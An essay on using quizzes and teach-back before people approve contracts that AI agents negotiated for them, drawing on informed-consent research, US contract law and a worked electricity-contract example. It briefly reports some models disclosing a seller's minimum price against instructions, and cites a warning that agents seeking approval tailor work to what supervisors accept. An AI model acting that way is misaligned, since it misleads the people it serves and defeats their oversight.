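# Comprehension checks and teach-back before people approve terms negotiated by AI

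## What a person approves when an AI agent has done the negotiating

A comprehension check tests whether a person understands a set of terms before agreeing to them. Doctors and medical researchers use these checks before patients consent to an operation or join a trial. The two main kinds are the quiz, where the person answers set questions about the terms, and teach-back, where the person explains them in their own words and whoever presented the terms corrects any mistakes.

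AI agents, meaning AI systems that negotiate terms on someone's behalf, have given these checks a new possible use. The approver is the person whom the deal will bind and who must approve or reject it. The other side is the counterparty, which may have its own agent. Consumer agents still mostly find goods and pay for them. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a 2026 overview from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US policy group, describes agents that deal with one another for different parties as only "edging closer to reality". When they do arrive, an approver may be shown a finished contract and a button to accept it. It is an open question whether a quiz or teach-back can make that approval an informed decision, and most of the evidence comes from medicine.

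### From instructions to a yes

Take an invented household that tells its agent to find a better electricity contract. The agent bargains with the supplier's agent and returns with these terms:

- The contract runs for 24 months.
- Electricity costs 24 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) for the first 300 kWh each month, and 40 cents for each kWh above that.
- Leaving early costs $12 for each month remaining.
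- The contract renews for another 12 months unless the customer cancels at least 30 days before the end.

The household's instructions came first, and they set both the agent's goal and the limits of its authority. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a standard summary of US common law, an agent's authority depends on what it reasonably believes its principal (the person it acts for) wants, based on what the principal has conveyed. Software may not be an agent in that legal sense. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think it is a mistake to equate the two, and instead use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Either way, as *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction*, a commentary on the legal-news site Mondaq, points out, permission to compare offers is different from permission to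 negotiate, spend, accept terms or renew. A household that typed "find me something cheaper" has said very little about which of these it permits, and nothing about the air conditioner it plans to buy in June.

The agents then bargain out of the approver's sight. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) gives a detailed example of this stage. In its simulation, ContractSim, one language model plays a customer who needs regular catering deliveries and another plays the supplier. Only the customer knows its budget and how much it values each dish, and only the supplier knows its costs and the risk of spoilage. They trade proposals in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds. A deal exists only when the customer accepts the supplier's latest formal contract; otherwise both sides keep what they had. Of 162 negotiations among three frontier models, 159 ended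 in agreement.

A person or program must then turn the conversation into a written agreement, and this step can introduce errors. For *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), researchers ran a small model through 30 negotiations and used a program to search the transcripts for agreements. The program marked three runs as failures, but when the researchers read those transcripts, they found that two had ended in agreement. In one, the agent had never written the word ACCEPT, and in the other it had put the word on the wrong line. A better extraction method removes most of this problem. Sajja and Zimmermann used a language model for the job, checked its work by hand and found no errors in the final agreements.

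A contract can record exactly what the agents agreed and still miss what the people wanted, and this kind of error is harder to catch. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. The bookings could satisfy every clause and the trip would still be useless. The paper suggests using an agent to explain each clause in ordinary language and then look for cases that comply with the text but that nobody intended.

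The approver gets a summary, which may be the only thing they read. If a contract's 24-cent rate covers only the first 300 kWh a month, "Electricity at 24 cents per kWh for two years" would be a fair summary for a household that never uses more than that, but misleading for one that does. Desai and Riedl want agents to explain their actions before they take them, not only after a mistake, so that the user can still correct or stop them.

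Approval is the last step. The Future of Privacy Forum lists confirmation prompts, alerts and caps on purchase size among the measures providers already use for it. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposed a common protocol that sends the agent's proposed action to a person for confirmation before anything happens and carries the exchange in a signed object. The draft, which expired in April 2026, was meant to stop an agent's fabrications from turning into actions the person never wanted. But a person who has misread the proposal can still confirm it.

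### What the finished terms leave out

People who bargain for a contract learn things that the contract does not record. Suppose the supplier's agent first offered the household a flat 28 cents per kWh with no exit fee, and the household's agent turned this down. At 300 kWh a month, the flat rate would have cost $84 and the agreed terms $72. At 450 kWh, the flat rate would have cost $126 and the agreed terms $132. The flat rate would have been cheaper for any household using more than 400 kWh a month. Someone who had followed the bargaining would know that the choice depended on how much electricity the household uses, but someone who reads only the four agreed terms has no reason to check whether it uses more than 400 kWh.

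The contract also doesn't show why each term was included. The household's agent may have accepted the $12 exit fee in exchange for the low price on the first 300 kWh, in which case a household that expects to move next year might gladly give up the low price to remove the fee. Or the supplier's agent may have added the fee in the last draft and the household's agent let it pass.

In ContractSim, Sajja and Zimmermann found that models on both sides often passed over a better proposal before accepting a worse one. Their measure of this regret reached 27.8% among the models playing customers and 31.5% among those playing suppliers. Of the final contracts, 15.1% left at least one party worse off than no deal. These contracts clustered in the two environments where prices and losses were most uncertain; elsewhere, every pairing of models did well on average. The agents added clauses for contingencies,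 such as a late or short delivery, only when the researchers prompted them to. The household's contract has the same gap if it has no clause for a move to a new home, and a missing clause is among the hardest things to notice in a summary.

Concessions are just as invisible. In the experiments of *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the seller's minimum price was $225,000, and several of the models playing the seller often disclosed it early, against their instructions. Human pairs settled around $230,000, while some of the models tended toward $225,000 whichever side they played. A seller asked to approve $225,000 would see that the price was within their limit, but not that their agent had disclosed that limit. These models were small, and old by late 2026 standards, but it is hard to judge negotiators by their results more generally. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*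 (2025) reports that language models could resemble human negotiators in overall results yet differ considerably in how they traded and what opportunities they later gave up.

None of these experiments had a person approve the terms at the end, and all of them used artificial settings. They are good evidence that agents make poor concessions, but weak evidence of how often agents would do so when negotiating over a household's electricity.

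### What a yes does in law

A signature usually binds people even if they haven't read the terms, and often they haven't. Clicking "I Agree" can have the same effect. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the US law firm Proskauer, treats the click as a possible electronic signature if the customer had notice of the terms and assented to them.

The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that 49 states have adopted. Under its section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms that resulted. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that an agent can probably bind its user with no human review. If so, the approval step in the electricity example exists largely because the provider chose to include it. When a person does take part, Ohio's version of section 14,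 which the legal database Trellis reproduces in *Automated transaction contracts terms*, requires only that the person was free to refuse and had reason to know that their action would complete the deal.

Section 10 of the UETA, which the West Virginia Legislature enacted as *Effect of change or error*, lets an individual undo a transaction that resulted from their own error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. On learning of the error, they must promptly tell the other side and take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, and they must not have benefited from it. The parties cannot contract out of this rule.

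It is uncertain how much this helps an approver. The section's wording protects a customer who mistakenly orders 100 mugs instead of one from a shop's automated system, but it does not clearly cover a mistake made by the customer's own agent. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* reads it more broadly, as letting customers reverse their own shopping agent's mistakes, and the Future of Privacy Forum leans the same way. Stern and Greenwood call the law here largely untested. On either reading, a chance to review the deal weakens the customer's case for reversing it. Stern and Greenwood advise providers to build in a review screen partly because a customer who could have corrected an error and did not has arguably adopted the transaction as final.

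Knowledge matters when a person approves an agent's unauthorised act afterwards, which the law calls ratification. Under the *Ratification* standard of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, the principal must have made a conscious decision to approve while in possession of "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". So if the household had forbidden any exit fee and the agent agreed to one anyway, a careless approval might not count as ratification. If the agent stayed within its instructions, there is nothing to ratify, and a careless approval is as valid as a careful one. The general law of mistake still applies, but it is narrow. As Stern and Greenwood set it out, one party's mistake undoes a contract only if it concerned a basic assumption, did that party real harm and was not a risk that party bore. The other side must also have had reason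 to know of the mistake, or enforcement must be unconscionable.

### How well people understand what they sign

Medicine has a higher standard, informed consent, under which nobody should treat or experiment on a person without that person's knowing agreement. It grew out of the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Declaration of Helsinki of 1964. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) lists its five elements. The person must be able to make the decision (capacity) and must make it without coercion or persuasion (voluntariness). Researchers must give all relevant information, including risks, benefits and alternatives (disclosure). The person must comprehend this information and see how it bears on their own situation (understanding), then decide whether to take part (decision).

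A contract summary with an approve button provides for disclosure and decision. Understanding is the element that it leaves to chance, and the medical record shows what happens then. Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies, covering 135 groups of trial participants or their parents, and left out studies that had tried some method of improving understanding. Their figures are therefore a baseline for consent without added help:

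| What participants understood | Share |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The risks and side-effects | 67.0% |
| Could name at least one risk | 54.9% |
| What a placebo is for | 53.3% |
| That chance decided their treatment | 52.1% |

All of these people, or a parent or guardian, were meant to have given informed consent. In the two rows on risk, about two-thirds understood the risks when researchers asked about them, but just over half could name one. People also did worse on several elements when the questions were open (the person has to supply the answer) than when they were closed (the person picks from a list). Tam and colleagues suspect that closed questions overstate understanding.

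The review also found no improvement in understanding over 30 years, despite new guidelines and many attempts at better consent procedures. It offers several explanations, including that trials have grown more complicated and that the analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect a gain. The studies differed widely, so the averages are rough. For example, the interval around the figure for randomisation runs from 41.3% to 62.7%.

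Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a smaller set of 14 studies, all using written questionnaires. Understanding of randomisation ranged from 10% in one study to 96% in another. Only 7% of participants in a malaria vaccine trial in Mali knew about side-effects, while in other trials nearly everyone did. Because results vary so much, a designer of checks can infer little about any particular group from the average. The review also adds little independent evidence to the earlier one by Tam and colleagues, which includes 12 of the same 14 studies.

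The best argument for checking comprehension is that people can misjudge how well they understand. In one study covered by Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 51.4% of 105 rheumatology patients in Argentina rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high when tested. They list patients' impression of being well informed among the barriers to understanding, along with physicians' overconfidence in their explanations. If neither side can judge from their own impression whether the explanation worked, someone has to check. An "I have read and understood" box on an electricity contract negotiated by an AI agent would collect the same kind of self-assessment that proved unreliable in the Argentine study.

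Some of the low scores may reflect forgetting. Researchers questioned some participants years after they had signed, and Tam and colleagues found that answers about risks and confidentiality were poorer when testing came later. An approver who answers questions with the terms still on screen should do better.

### Three things to ask about the electricity contract

Quizzes in the medical trials usually come with feedback, a method known as test/feedback, in which the explainer corrects wrong answers and often asks the questions again. For the electricity contract, the quiz might open with a recall question, such as what the fee for leaving early is for each month remaining. The approver can answer "$12" by repeating the terms, without any idea of what leaving would cost them in total.

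An inference question requires the approver to apply the terms to a case that they do not spell out. For example, the approver might be asked for the bill in a month when the household uses 450 kWh. The first 300 kWh cost $72 and the other 150 cost $60, so the bill is $132. Someone who noticed only the 24-cent price will say $108. The approver might also be asked what it would cost to leave after month 10. Fourteen months remain at $12 each, so the answer is $168. This is close to what *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes for the travel booking, where a worked case shows a meaning that is easy to miss in the clause alone. Consent research has rarely used such questions. In all but one of Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's studies, the questionnaire tested recall, and in the exception patients could look up the answers in the form.

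In teach-back, which some trials call repeat back, the approver first explains the terms in their own words, for example, "It's 24 cents, a bit more if we use a lot, and we can get out for $12." The explainer, who may be a person or an AI system, says that the fee is $12 for every month left and that the price above 300 kWh is 40 cents, then asks the approver to explain the terms again until they get them right. Either a comprehension check or teach-back can serve as a gate, meaning that approval does not count until the approver passes, or it can inform a decision that the approver is free to make regardless of the result.

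Understanding the terms doesn't settle whether the deal suits this household or what its agent gave up to get it. The first question has no standard correct answer. Desai and Riedl quote the agency-law scholar Deborah DeMott, who says that only principals can judge what best serves their own interests, and only the household knows whether it is likely to move or to run an air conditioner all summer. But it can't know that its agent refused a flat rate of 28 cents unless someone tells it. The Future of Privacy Forum describes action logs that record what an agent decided, when and why, and such a log could show the refused offer. Without one, an approver could answer every question about the four terms correctly and not know that there had been another offer.

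## The case for requiring a passed test before approval

The argument for requiring people to pass a comprehension check before they approve terms starts from what it means to authorise something. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) define informed consent as a person intentionally authorising a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. They compare a patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal, since neither has given permission.

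On their account, a person who authorises something takes on responsibility for it and gives someone else the right to carry it out, and must understand that they are doing so. A household that accepts the electricity contract takes on 24 months of bills and gives the supplier the right to charge them. Suppose it wrongly believes it has agreed to 24 cents for every kWh. Then it has signed a contract it didn't mean to authorise. If authority comes only from an act done with understanding, the household's approval gives the supplier none, so anyone who wants that authority should find out what the approver understands before acting on the approval.

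Faden and Beauchamp's account of informed consent fits deals negotiated by AI quite well. They call it "a matter of indifference where or how the proposal being authorized originates", so an approver need not have taken part in the bargaining. Nobody has to explain the terms either. A physician about to have an operation can give informed consent with no disclosure at all, because she already knows what the operation involves. The approver's understanding is what matters, however they came by it, and a test measures that understanding more directly than a rule about what a summary must contain.

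Law and hospital practice mostly rely on rules about procedure. Faden and Beauchamp call consent that satisfies such rules "effective", and they show how much it can differ from real authorisation. They cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not. A signature is also little evidence that anyone explained the form. *Understood Consent Versus Informed Consent*, a paper on research with children, cites a survey in which one in seven trial participants said that nobody on the research team had gone through the form with them. Rules can also invalidate real authorisation. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a 19-year-old who decides, after careful thought, to give a kidney to her twin, but whose consent is not effective because the age of consent to surgery in her state is 21.

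They use both kinds of error to compare sets of rules. Other things being equal, one set is better if it produces more genuine authorisations, turns away fewer people who understand and lets through fewer people who don't. They also count the costs to institutions and patients, and they see no rational way to choose what percentage of authorisations must be genuine for a set of rules to be acceptable. Requiring a passed test should reduce the number of people who get through without understanding, but how many people it wrongly turns away depends on the details of the test.

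Applying this argument to household contracts instead of hospitals takes some care. Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research, and they remark that contracts and leases usually speak of "express written consent" instead. Even within medicine, they would leave many routine, low-risk decisions to the doctor. The entry *Informed Consent* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise ties the requirement to substantial rather than trivial intrusions. So the argument is stronger for a two-year contract than for a box of printer paper. Faden and Beauchamp also accept that a patient could autonomously authorise a physician to make every treatment decision. A household could similarly authorise its agent to accept any contract within certain limits, but it would then need to understand those limits. Requiring a passed test on the finished terms makes sense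 where the household has kept the final decision for itself.

### Approving without understanding

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, raises a similar worry about the supervision of AI agents, mostly in software. He uses the term "checkpoint" for oversight that only asks a person to approve or reject an agent's output, which someone who understands nothing about the output can do. One of his examples is a coding agent that asks its user to allow or deny a command when the user cannot realistically assess the consequences in the time available.

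Adding an explanation may not help, because the same sentence in an agent's account of its work might inform the approver or simply win approval. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. He also warns that an agent that succeeds by getting approval will check its work against its model of what the supervisor accepts, which may differ from what the task requires.

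Lumbroso would have the agent state, with every consequential choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently, in a form that someone else can test. For the electricity contract, the agent might record that it chose the two-step price because the household uses less than 400 kWh a month, and that above 400 it would have taken the flat rate of 28 cents. The household could check this against its old bills. Lumbroso does not propose a quiz, and he does not blame the approval step itself, since a one-word yes can follow real deliberation if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. But the record helps only an approver who reads and understands it, and a required test is one way to find out whether they have. The agent's stated condition would also make a good test question.

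### Gates in medical research

Researchers have for years required people to pass a test before consenting, often in studies that ask healthy people to take a risk. *Lessons learnt from the first controlled human malaria infection study* (Hodgson, Juma and colleagues, 2015) describes a strict version from a study in Nairobi that deliberately infected 28 healthy adults with malaria. Volunteers received an information sheet at least 24 hours before their screening visit, where they discussed the study one-to-one with a physician on the team. They then had to answer every question on a written questionnaire correctly before they could consent. They had at most three attempts, and after each one they could ask the investigator to clarify any point.

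All 146 people screened needed at least two attempts, and 55% needed three. The wording implies that everyone eventually passed. About 66 would have passed if the limit had been two attempts, and none if it had been one. Volunteers had to have finished secondary school, and the team had advertised the study at Nairobi's medical schools. Some may have taken the first attempt lightly because they knew they had two more. Hodgson and colleagues read the result as a sign that volunteers had difficulty understanding a complex study, and they planned longer information meetings for future ones. They found the questionnaire useful for locating gaps in each person's understanding, which the investigator could then discuss with them.

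Nyasani, Mutua and colleagues (2018), in *Reported willingness to participate in a hypothetical HIV vaccine trial*, gave recruits more of the help before the test. They were recruiting in Kangemi, an informal settlement in Nairobi, for an observational study that would supply volunteers to a later vaccine trial. Recruits attended group sessions, a seminar and an average of three individual sessions with a nurse counsellor. They then had two attempts to answer at least 8 of 10 questions correctly. The description of the procedure doesn't mention any correction between attempts.

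A required test can only catch misunderstandings that its questions cover. In the same study, 94 participants said they would join a future vaccine trial, and 17 of them gave as their main reason that the vaccine would protect them from HIV, which an experimental vaccine may not do. All 17 had passed the test, but it covered the observational study, and the information they had received did not describe what a vaccine trial involves.

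Other required tests differ in who takes them and what happens to the remaining errors. *A dose-reduction HPV vaccine immunobridging trial of two HPV vaccines*, the protocol for a trial among girls in Tanzania, required a score above 90% and allowed two retakes. Girls aged 12 and over had to pass the test themselves, and a parent or guardian took it for younger girls. *Optimizing the HIV/AIDS informed consent process in India* describes a test for women before HIV screening. A counsellor asked each woman eight questions, including open ones such as how HIV spreads, and she needed six adequate answers to pass. The counsellor could go back over anything she had misunderstood before she signed, so a woman who passed with two wrong answers could still have both corrected.

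### What a pass mark is worth

Those pass marks range from 75% to 100%, and choosing one is largely a matter of judgement. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study of comprehension, participants averaged 6.81 out of 8, but the test had no validated cut-off, so nobody can say which score would have been enough.

How demanding a pass mark is depends on how easily someone can reach it by guessing. On a test of ten true/false questions with a pass mark of eight, someone who guesses every answer has a 5.5% chance of passing. Of the 1,024 equally likely sets of answers, 45 have exactly eight right, ten have nine and one has all ten, which makes 56 passing sets.

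Most approvers will know something, however. Someone who knows six answers and guesses the other four needs at least two correct guesses to pass, which happens in 11 of the 16 possible cases, or 69% of the time. If they can try again with fresh, independent guesses, they fail only when both attempts fail, so their chance of passing is 1 − (5/16)², or 90%. The table gives the same calculation for other versions of the test, assuming that people learn nothing between attempts.

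| Ten questions | Pass mark | Guesses all ten, one attempt | Knows six, one attempt | Knows six, two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 8 | 5.5% | 69% | 90% |
| True/false | 9 | 1.1% | 31% | 53% |
| True/false | 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |
| Four options | 8 | 0.04% | 26% | 45% |

On a true/false test, people who guess get about half of the questions they don't know right, so someone who knows 60% of the answers can expect to score 80%. Making the test longer barely changes this. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, a person who knows 12 of the answers still passes 64% of the time. Offering four options per question reduces the effect of guessing more, and asking for a figure or an explanation in the person's own words nearly eliminates it.

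Raising the pass mark fails more people who understand all the terms, because they still make slips. If they get one question in 20 wrong through carelessness, a test that requires ten out of ten in a single attempt would fail 40% of them. Given three attempts, 94% of them would pass, compared with 18% of people who know six answers and guess the rest. With a pass mark of 8 and two attempts, nearly everyone who knows the terms would pass, but so would 90% of the guessers. On these assumptions, a high pass mark with several attempts separates the two groups much better than a low one with few.

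Feedback can undo that advantage. Telling someone that their answer to a true/false question was wrong also tells them the right one. The person who knew six answers could correct the others and score ten out of ten on the next attempt without understanding the terms any better. If the test reports only that something was wrong, without saying which answer, they don't know what to read again. Explaining the point and then asking a new question about the same term avoids both problems. An approver who gets the electricity bill for 450 kWh wrong could hear how the two prices work and then calculate the bill for 380 kWh. The answer is $104, so remembering the earlier answer of $132 doesn't help. A better score on the new question would still be only indirect evidence of understanding.

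A single pass mark also gives every question equal weight. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10, an approver could get the questions on the exit fee and the automatic renewal wrong and still pass. The designer can require correct answers on the most expensive terms, or have every remaining error corrected before the person signs, as the Indian counsellors did.

### People the gate would shut out

Requiring a passed test may turn away people with less schooling or people working in a second language, even though they have as much right to the deal as anyone else. Lindegger, Quayle and colleagues (2012), in *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding (AoU) tool for AIDS vaccine trials*, point out that true/false and multiple-choice tests can be difficult for volunteers with limited education or no experience of taking tests. Such a person may understand the study and still fail, an error that Faden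 and Beauchamp call a false negative. Chaisson, Kass and colleagues (2011), in *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants*, say that language barriers make incomplete understanding worse. The Nairobi malaria study avoided much of this problem only by excluding anyone without secondary schooling before they reached the questionnaire.

De Sutter, Verreydt and colleagues (2022), in *Using provocative design to foster electronic informed consent innovation*, asked 30 people in Belgium who had taken part in clinical trials to react to four versions of an on-screen test. Most liked the general idea of a test. They widely rejected the version that allowed a single attempt and excluded anyone who made a mistake, saying that people slip up and that it would be unacceptable to exclude patients who saw a trial as a chance to improve their health. They also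 worried that people could guess their way through a version with unlimited attempts and no explanations, and they suggested a limit. They valued a version that explained wrong answers and offered more information before each question. They said some people would skip an optional test and might then be unaware of their responsibilities in the study.

Two-thirds of this group had a university degree, and all of them were judging hypothetical screens, so their views are weak evidence of how a required test feels to someone who can barely read the form. *Implementation of Electronic Informed Consent in Biomedical Research and Stakeholders' Perspectives* (De Sutter, Zaçe and colleagues, 2020) does report that research participants warned that a quiz before signing should not feel like a test.

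Removing the test requirement does not make these people better informed, however. In *Strategies for engaging "hard-to-reach" populations in a panel for digital health research*, an expert who works with vulnerable groups in the Netherlands describes people who sign the consent letter even though their Dutch is too limited to read it. The expert doubts that this is ethical. A summary and an accept button serve such people worst, so they have the most to gain from a check that reveals they have not understood, provided that somebody then acts on the result.

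Defenders of required tests therefore reply that people who fail should get more help. Researchers who work with older people and people with low literacy have built procedures on this principle. *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans*, a trial protocol, describes a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, which staff read aloud and paraphrase. They then use teach-back, but anyone who has not passed after three attempts is ineligible. *Engaging English- and Spanish-speaking older adults with and without possible cognitive impairment*, the protocol of a later trial, describes a similar process in which staff repeat the explanation, focusing on what the person missed, until the person understands.

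One reason to cap the number of attempts is that repeated explanations take staff time. An AI system could explain an electricity contract many times at little cost, and in the approver's own language, so there is less reason for a low limit when the test is for consumers. Some people will still not pass. Faden and Beauchamp stress that competence is specific to a task, so a person who can't work out a two-step tariff may be able to manage the rest of their affairs. Where someone cannot make a decision autonomously, they would look for another way to authorise it, which for a household might mean involving a relative.

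Help does not fully answer the objection. Someone may still not understand the terms after several explanations and yet be better off with the contract than without it. Requiring that person to pass a test before approving would cost them money. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* argues that treating consent as autonomous authorisation harms people's interests by preventing them from joining research they don't substantially understand, even when joining would probably fit their preferences. Reserving strict tests for higher-stakes decisions can limit this harm, and some electronic consent systems have moved in that direction. De Sutter and colleagues describe one that at first required every answer to be correct but in later studies let people enrol despite errors. Its designer thought the later approach appropriate mainly for lower-risk observational research.

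### A gate on the electricity contract

For the household's contract, a gate might consist of five questions, with the terms on screen throughout:

1. What would the bill be in a month when you use 450 kWh? ($132)
2. What would it cost to leave after month 10? ($168)
3. If you do nothing, how many months will the contract run in total before it next comes up for renewal? (36)
4. Your agent turned down a flat price of 28 cents per kWh. At what monthly use would that have been cheaper? (Above 400 kWh)
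5. What happens when you press "accept"? (The contract becomes binding, with no further step)

The approver types each answer, so there are no options to guess from. The fourth question needs the agent's log. The last question covers Faden and Beauchamp's requirement that people who authorise something know they are taking on responsibility and letting someone else proceed. Someone other than the supplier should choose the questions, since the supplier wants the sale.

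All five answers must be right, because each concerns a costly misunderstanding. After a wrong answer, the approver gets an explanation and a new question on the same term with different figures. After three failures on the same term, a person calls the approver, or the approver can bring in a relative. The agent should already have arranged for the offer to stay open while this happens. Rejecting the contract requires no test. Faden and Beauchamp hold informed refusal to the same standard of understanding as informed consent, but a household that says no keeps its current contract and can usually look for another deal.

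Writing the questions can also expose gaps in the terms. The contract doesn't make clear whether the $12 exit fee applies during the renewed year, so nobody could write a fair question about the cost of leaving in month 30. The agent would have to settle this with the supplier before the household saw the test.

Suppose the approver answers the first question with $108, having applied 24 cents to all 450 kWh. After reading the explanation, they correctly answer $104 for 380 kWh. They then check last July's bill and see that they used 500 kWh. That much electricity would cost $152 under the contract, compared with $140 at the flat rate the agent refused. They can still approve if most months are nearer 300 kWh, but they may prefer to send the agent back to ask for the flat rate.

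## The case for teach-back as a test of the explanation

People who train doctors and researchers in teach-back treat a wrong answer as a fault in the explanation, whereas a gate counts it against the approver. The MRCT Center's *Applied Health Literacy* (2025), a set of training slides from a policy centre that works on clinical trials, describes teach-back as "NOT a test of the person" but a way to measure how well someone has explained something.

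If a person's account in teach-back is wrong, the explainer puts the point differently and checks again until the account is right, so there is no pass mark. The National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses standards for health care, has recommended a similar check before treatment. According to the Commonwealth Fund, a US health foundation, the Forum wants providers to ask patients to say what they believe they have agreed to.

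### How teach-back works

In *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022) note that medicine has no standard definition of teach-back. In their definition, the explainer must begin with a framing statement, such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly". The person then says what they understood, the explainer corrects it in a way that suits their level of understanding, and the person tries again.

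The framing statement puts the focus on how well the clinician communicated, and Seely and colleagues think it may spare the patient some embarrassment. Someone afraid of looking foolish can always say "yes, I understand", and the explainer then won't know whether the explanation worked.

The MRCT Center's slides add that the explainer should warn people at the start that they will be asked to go over the main points, and should check after each topic instead of saving everything for the end. The questions should be open. For a clinical trial, they might include what the person will have to do, how many times they will need to come back and what harm the study could cause them. The slides also suggest asking what the person will tell their partner about the study.

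Asking people what they will do can reveal mistakes that asking them to repeat what they learned would miss. The slides describe a teenager with diabetes who had learned to inject insulin into an orange, the usual way to practise, but had not understood that the real injections went into their own body. The teenager ended up in hospital with high blood sugar. A nurse who asked for a demonstration would have seen a correct injection. Asking "What will you do when you get home?" would have been more likely to expose the problem.

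### A misunderstanding about the exit fee

Suppose an AI system has explained the four terms of the electricity contract to the household. It then says, "I covered a lot, and I want to make sure I was clear. How would you describe this contract to your partner tonight?" The approver says that it lasts two years and costs 24 cents, or 40 if they use a lot, "and if we move next year we just pay the $12 and we're out".

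The approver has the right figure but misunderstands what it means. The explainer says it should have made clearer that the $12 applies to every month left on the contract, and asks when they might move. The approver says after about ten months. The explainer replies that moving then would cost $168, and asks for the second account with a different date, the end of month 18. The approver correctly answers, "Six months left, so $72."

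An inference question about leaving after month 10 would also have caught the mistake, but it probably wouldn't have revealed that the household expects to move. Knowing that, the agent could go back to the supplier and offer to accept a somewhat higher price in return for dropping the fee.

The exchange also exposes a fault in the summary. If it read "exit fee: $12", other customers will misread it in the same way, and whoever wrote it can change it to "$12 for each month left, up to $288". (Leaving on the first day would mean paying for all 24 months.)

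A weakness of teach-back, compared with a quiz, is that the approver chooses what to talk about. An approver who never mentions the fee for leaving early may understand it fully or may never have noticed it. So the explainer still needs a list of the costly terms and has to ask about any that the approver leaves out.

### Why explaining might reveal what rereading hides

Teach-back is meant to correct the kind of overconfidence that Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand the way things work. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) described lay explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and added that most people think their own are better than they are.

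*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard experiment. People rate from 1 to 7 how well they understand something ordinary, such as a zipper. They then write a complete causal explanation of how it works, step by step, and rate their understanding again, usually lower. The common interpretation is that writing the explanation makes people notice the steps they can't supply. Rereading a text doesn't have this effect, because the text supplies every step.

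People seem not to show the illusion for plain facts, such as the names of capital cities. If contracts work the same way, explaining will help most with terms that involve a process or calculation, such as how 450 kWh turns into a bill of $132. It will help less with the length of the contract, which the approver either knows or doesn't.

Meyers and colleagues ran three experiments of their own, with 240, 327 and 264 online participants, and registered their plans in advance. They found the basic effect again. The second and third experiments also had a comparison group that explained nothing, which matters because people often give lower ratings the second time they are asked, whatever happens in between.

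They also found that people who tried to explain a zipper then reported knowing less about how snow forms, which doesn't fit the usual interpretation well. If explaining one thing lowers confidence in unrelated things, it may produce a general feeling of ignorance rather than point people to a particular gap. An approver who stumbles over the renewal clause might then doubt the whole contract. That may be healthy, but the explainer would still need to tell them which part they got wrong.

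These experiments measured how well people thought they understood, so a lower rating shows that they became more modest, not that they learned more. It is doubtful that this modesty changes what people do. Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that asking people to explain how a policy would work made their political views less extreme. Crawford and Ruscio repeated the work in three preregistered studies of 306, 405 and 343 people (*Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, 2021), and none of the key effects was statistically significant. An approver who finds they can't explain a contract might feel less sure of it but still accept it.

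Explaining has better support as a way to learn. Meyers and colleagues cite research in which explaining a topic often taught people more than reading the material twice. Teach-back could therefore help an approver even when the explainer has nothing to correct.

### A gain of less than one question

The largest trial of teach-back in consent to surgery is Fink and colleagues (2010), *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back*. It enrolled 575 patients at seven US veterans' hospitals who were waiting for surgery to clear a neck artery, remove the gallbladder, remove the prostate or replace a hip. The hospitals already used a computer program to obtain consent. For 276 randomly chosen patients, the program also prompted the doctor to ask the patient to recount what they had heard. The other 299 went through the program without this step.

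Right after the consent discussion, every patient answered a questionnaire of 23 to 26 questions, depending on the operation. Patients who had repeated the information back averaged 71.4%, and the others averaged 68.2%. If repeating it back had made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.03).

The gain of 3.2 percentage points is very small, about 0.8 of a question on a 26-question test. Working back from the p-value gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 6 points, so the true effect could be close to nothing or nearly twice what the trial found. Among the four operations, neck-artery patients gained the most, at 73.4% against 67.7%, but the best of four results probably overstates the benefit. The trial was also unblinded, and it tested everyone immediately, so the scores don't measure what patients still knew on the day of the operation.

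These wrong answers may partly reflect what doctors accepted as a good enough account. *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent* (Prochazka, Fink and colleagues, 2014), a second analysis of the same trial, reports that patients in the repeat-back group could not sign until they had satisfactorily expressed the key elements. Yet on average these patients still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. Either the questionnaire went well beyond the key elements or the doctors were easy to satisfy. Asking patients to explain more points would fix the first problem, and judging their explanations more strictly would fix the second.

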